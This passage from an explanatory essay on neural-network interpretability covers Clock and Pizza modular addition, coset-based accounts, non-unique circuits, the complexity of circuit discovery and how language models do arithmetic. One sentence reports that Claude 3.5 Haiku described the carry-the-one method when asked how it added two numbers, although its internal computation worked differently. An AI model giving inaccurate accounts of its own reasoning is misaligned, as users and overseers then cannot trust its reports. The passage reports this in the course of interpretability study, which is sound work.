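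The new network took the point halfway between the two numbers. Suppose it has to add 5 and 9 on an ordinary clock face. The halfway point lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that gives 420, or 60 degrees after a full turn. For every pair that adds up to 2, the halfway point is on the same line through the centre, as in this table (the edge of the clock is at distance 1):

| Pair | Angles | Direction of halfway point | Doubled | Distance from centre |
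|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 9 | 150°, 270° | 210° | 60° | 0.5 |
| 6 and 8 | 180°, 240° | 210° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 12 and 2 | 0°, 60° | 30° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 4 and 10 | 120°, 300° | None | None | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because the network only has to determine which slice of the circle contains the halfway point. The method fails on opposite numbers such as 4 and 10, because the halfway point of every opposite pair is the centre, whatever the sum. A clock with 59 hours has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones cause similar trouble. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another.

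In the Pizza method, but not the Clock, the score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the inputs are. In the network with fixed attention, it did. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, and three gave 91.4%.

A researcher who knew only the Clock could have taken 75% as a decent fit and attributed the rest to noise. Zhong and colleagues also found that varying the network's width or the strength of its attention switched it sharply between the two methods. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others used neither method.

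### One procedure or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, thirteen whole numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only one of them, 10, also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

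In a network, the neurons narrow down the answer. On a clock with 66 hours, a neuron with a step size of 11 responds the same way to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Mathematicians call a set of such numbers a coset. A clock with 67 hours has no useful exact cosets, because 67 is prime, but a neuron can still respond to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. The network combines neurons with different step sizes, and the answer is the number that belongs to all their sets.

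They also worked out how many step sizes, $m$, a network needs. If it picks them at random for a clock with $n$ hours, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

A clock with 113 hours needs six step sizes for a 90% chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the top score, and a clock with a million hours needs only 13. The number of step sizes in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In many different networks, simple waves could replace first-layer neurons without reducing accuracy, but later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

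McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. Software engineers would agree that such programs can share a design. But leaving out details can always make a description fit more systems. For example, "combine clues until one answer remains" also describes how people solve crosswords. The coset account avoids this problem because it makes a testable prediction about how many step sizes a network will learn, which could have turned out wrong.

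We still need the more detailed accounts to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because only networks that use the Pizza have trouble with opposite numbers. Whether we count one algorithm or two therefore depends on the level of detail we choose, as does the number of components we count in Linux.

### Four accounts of reordering five objects

Researchers had more trouble with networks that combine reorderings. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another is equivalent to a single reordering. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the equivalent one.

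*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed a generalisation of the Clock in which the network represents each reordering as a matrix and combines reorderings by multiplying their matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers that acts on a list much as a rotation acts on a point.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. On their account, the neurons track cosets, such as all the reorderings that put a certain object in a certain place. A neuron adds one number from each of the two inputs and fires if the total is positive. A partner neuron with the signs reversed fires if the total is negative. If neither neuron fires, the two numbers have canceled, which means the combined reordering puts the object in that place. With 25 such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, the network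 can identify any of the 120 results.

Stander and colleagues tested this with interventions on the network, but still call it "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions", even for a task this simple.

The third account, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The weights contain a small set of points, and the matrices from the first account move these points onto one another. In some networks that reorder four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. The first two accounts each described part of the mechanism.

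Proofs about accuracy helped the researchers choose between the accounts. Using the third account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks that reorder five objects. This took one-third as long as checking every input. Neither earlier account alone gave a useful guarantee. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete, or the proof may allow for more error than there is.

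McCracken and colleagues give the fourth account. They side with Stander and colleagues, and conjecture that networks learn cosets or approximate cosets for every operation of this kind. They have not tested the many operations that are more complicated than clock addition but simpler than arbitrary reordering.

This history suggests that some disagreements come from incomplete work and can be resolved. It is also a reason to be cautious about confident explanations of language models, because researchers disagreed even though these networks had only one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

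### Counting the circuits that pass

A tiny network can have several correct circuits even when we know everything about it. Suppose a network with four neurons should output "yes" if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It adds up the neurons' contributions and outputs "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

| Neuron | Inputs 0, 0 | Inputs 1, 0 | Inputs 0, 1 | Inputs 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
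| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each of the four neurons can be kept or set to zero, which gives 16 combinations, and six of them give the right answer on every input. Two of the six, A with B and C with D, fail if either neuron is removed. A and B together compute "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first", while C and D together compute "at least one, but not both". Researchers who first look for a small circuit could find either pair and explain it correctly, and those who start with one of the two algorithms and look for where the network carries it out would succeed with either algorithm.

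If someone removes A and B from the whole network, it still works, so A and B can't be the whole explanation. The network computes the answer in both ways and adds the results.

Such tests also have gaps. Researchers often require a circuit to be faithful, complete (nothing important is missing) and minimal (nothing in it is superfluous). *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* examined the formal versions of these requirements used for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, and found that a circuit can meet all three and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. Removing a component makes some incomplete circuits complete.

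Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Fu cite 2026 work by Chen and colleagues, who penalised overlap while searching for circuits and found structurally different, faithful circuits for the same task. They also cite more encouraging work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that the algorithm for a task persisted across training and model size even though the attention heads carrying it out changed. If that is typical, a claim about the algorithm is safer than a list of heads. But such a claim also requires limits on how the algorithm maps onto the network, because without them almost any algorithm fits.

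### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Researchers can't solve the problem by checking every circuit, because each extra neuron doubles the time it takes. A network with 50 neurons has more than a quadrillion subsets of neurons, and testing a million per second would take about 36 years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth. For networks made only of layers of neurons, they classified many questions about circuits by their worst-case difficulty.

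| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most a given size that gives the network's answer on one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that gives the network's answer on every input? | Harder still, by standard assumptions |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Fast |
| Which circuit works on one input, and what is one neuron it can't lose? | Fast |
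| Does the answer survive the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group? | Practical if the group is small |

NP-complete problems include many well-known problems in scheduling and logic. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Using a network with few layers doesn't remove the difficulty. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't either, because under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee a size arbitrarily close to the smallest.

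Fast methods can answer the fourth question in the table. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and needs that neuron, but any number of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC (circuits) is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find the smallest ones. That would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

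These worst-case results show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method works on every possible network, but trained networks might be easier than the hardest ones. Logic solvers routinely handle large NP-complete problems that arise in practice, and researchers could translate questions about single inputs into a form these solvers accept. Because experimental results have been inconsistent, Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easier, but they leave the possibility open.

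The results also don't rule out that a person or an AI model could guess correctly which neurons matter, and one run of the network is enough to test a guess on a given input. A researcher may not need the smallest circuit either. A circuit with 30 neurons may explain a behaviour well enough even if 24 would do, just as engineers use Bunch without knowing whether a better grouping exists.

### Programs without a design

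The cases so far had at least one compact description, but some programs may have none. In *Big Ball of Mud* (1997), Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder describe programs that grow through quick repairs until any part may depend on any other. They argue that this is the most common kind of software design, and that it persists because such programs work and tidying them costs money.

If a program has ten components, there are 90 possible one-way dependencies between them. If 85 exist, the shortest accurate description may be a list of the five that don't. A clustering tool will still return a neat set of clusters, because it has no other kind of output. An engineer who suspects a tangle should compare those clusters with the ones the tool returns when the dependencies are shuffled, and may have to report that there is little design to recover.

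When no short description fits a program, engineers can improve the program and describe the cleaner version, but an interpretability researcher who retrains a network to make it tidier has explained a network different from the original.

### Arithmetic by many rough rules

Language models may do some tasks with the equivalent of tangled code. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) studied simple arithmetic in several models and found neither a general method nor a memorised table. Many of the important neurons followed narrow rules. For instance, one neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when dividing the answer by a certain number leaves a particular remainder. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule.

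For 36 + 59, one rule might favour answers in the nineties and another might favour answers ending in 5, so together they favour 95. Nikankin and colleagues call a collection of such rules a "bag of heuristics", and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy. If they are right, an accurate explanation is a long list of neurons and rules.

Anthropic's attribution graphs from March 2025 give some evidence that a model's arithmetic can have a short description. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one. The two cooperating paths are much easier to describe than a collection of separate rules, although the graph is a simplified account of a single sum.

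*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) is evidence for a compact method. In three medium-sized language models, it found numbers arranged on a helix, which combines a line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models appeared to add using something like the Clock. The paper did not determine exactly how the models combine the two inputs' helices, so narrow rules could still be doing that step.

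The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds most strongly to answers ending in 5 could implement an isolated rule, or it could be part of a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. Researchers could tell which by measuring its response to answers ending in other digits. An isolated rule should produce about the same weak response to all of them, whereas a wave should produce about 80% of the full response to answers ending in 4 or 6, and the weakest response to those ending in 0. If most of the supposed heuristics turned out to be waves with a few shared periods, a short formula could replace the long list.

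Something like this happened with multiplication on a clock. Earlier work suggested that networks needed every possible step size for it, which made the algorithm look much messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mess came from using a mathematical tool suited to addition. On a clock with 7 hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
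|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, a network can look up their exponents as powers of 3, which are 2 and 3, and add them to get 5. The fifth power of 3 is 5 modulo 7, which is the right answer because 12 is 5 more than 7. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the network needed only a few step sizes, and its neurons fell into clear groups.

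Failure to find a short description is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every object, so researchers can't expect a test that always shows whether a short one exists. They can report how much of a network's behaviour their best short description predicts, and publish the inputs on which it fails. Someone with a better way of arranging the numbers may then find a pattern in the failures.
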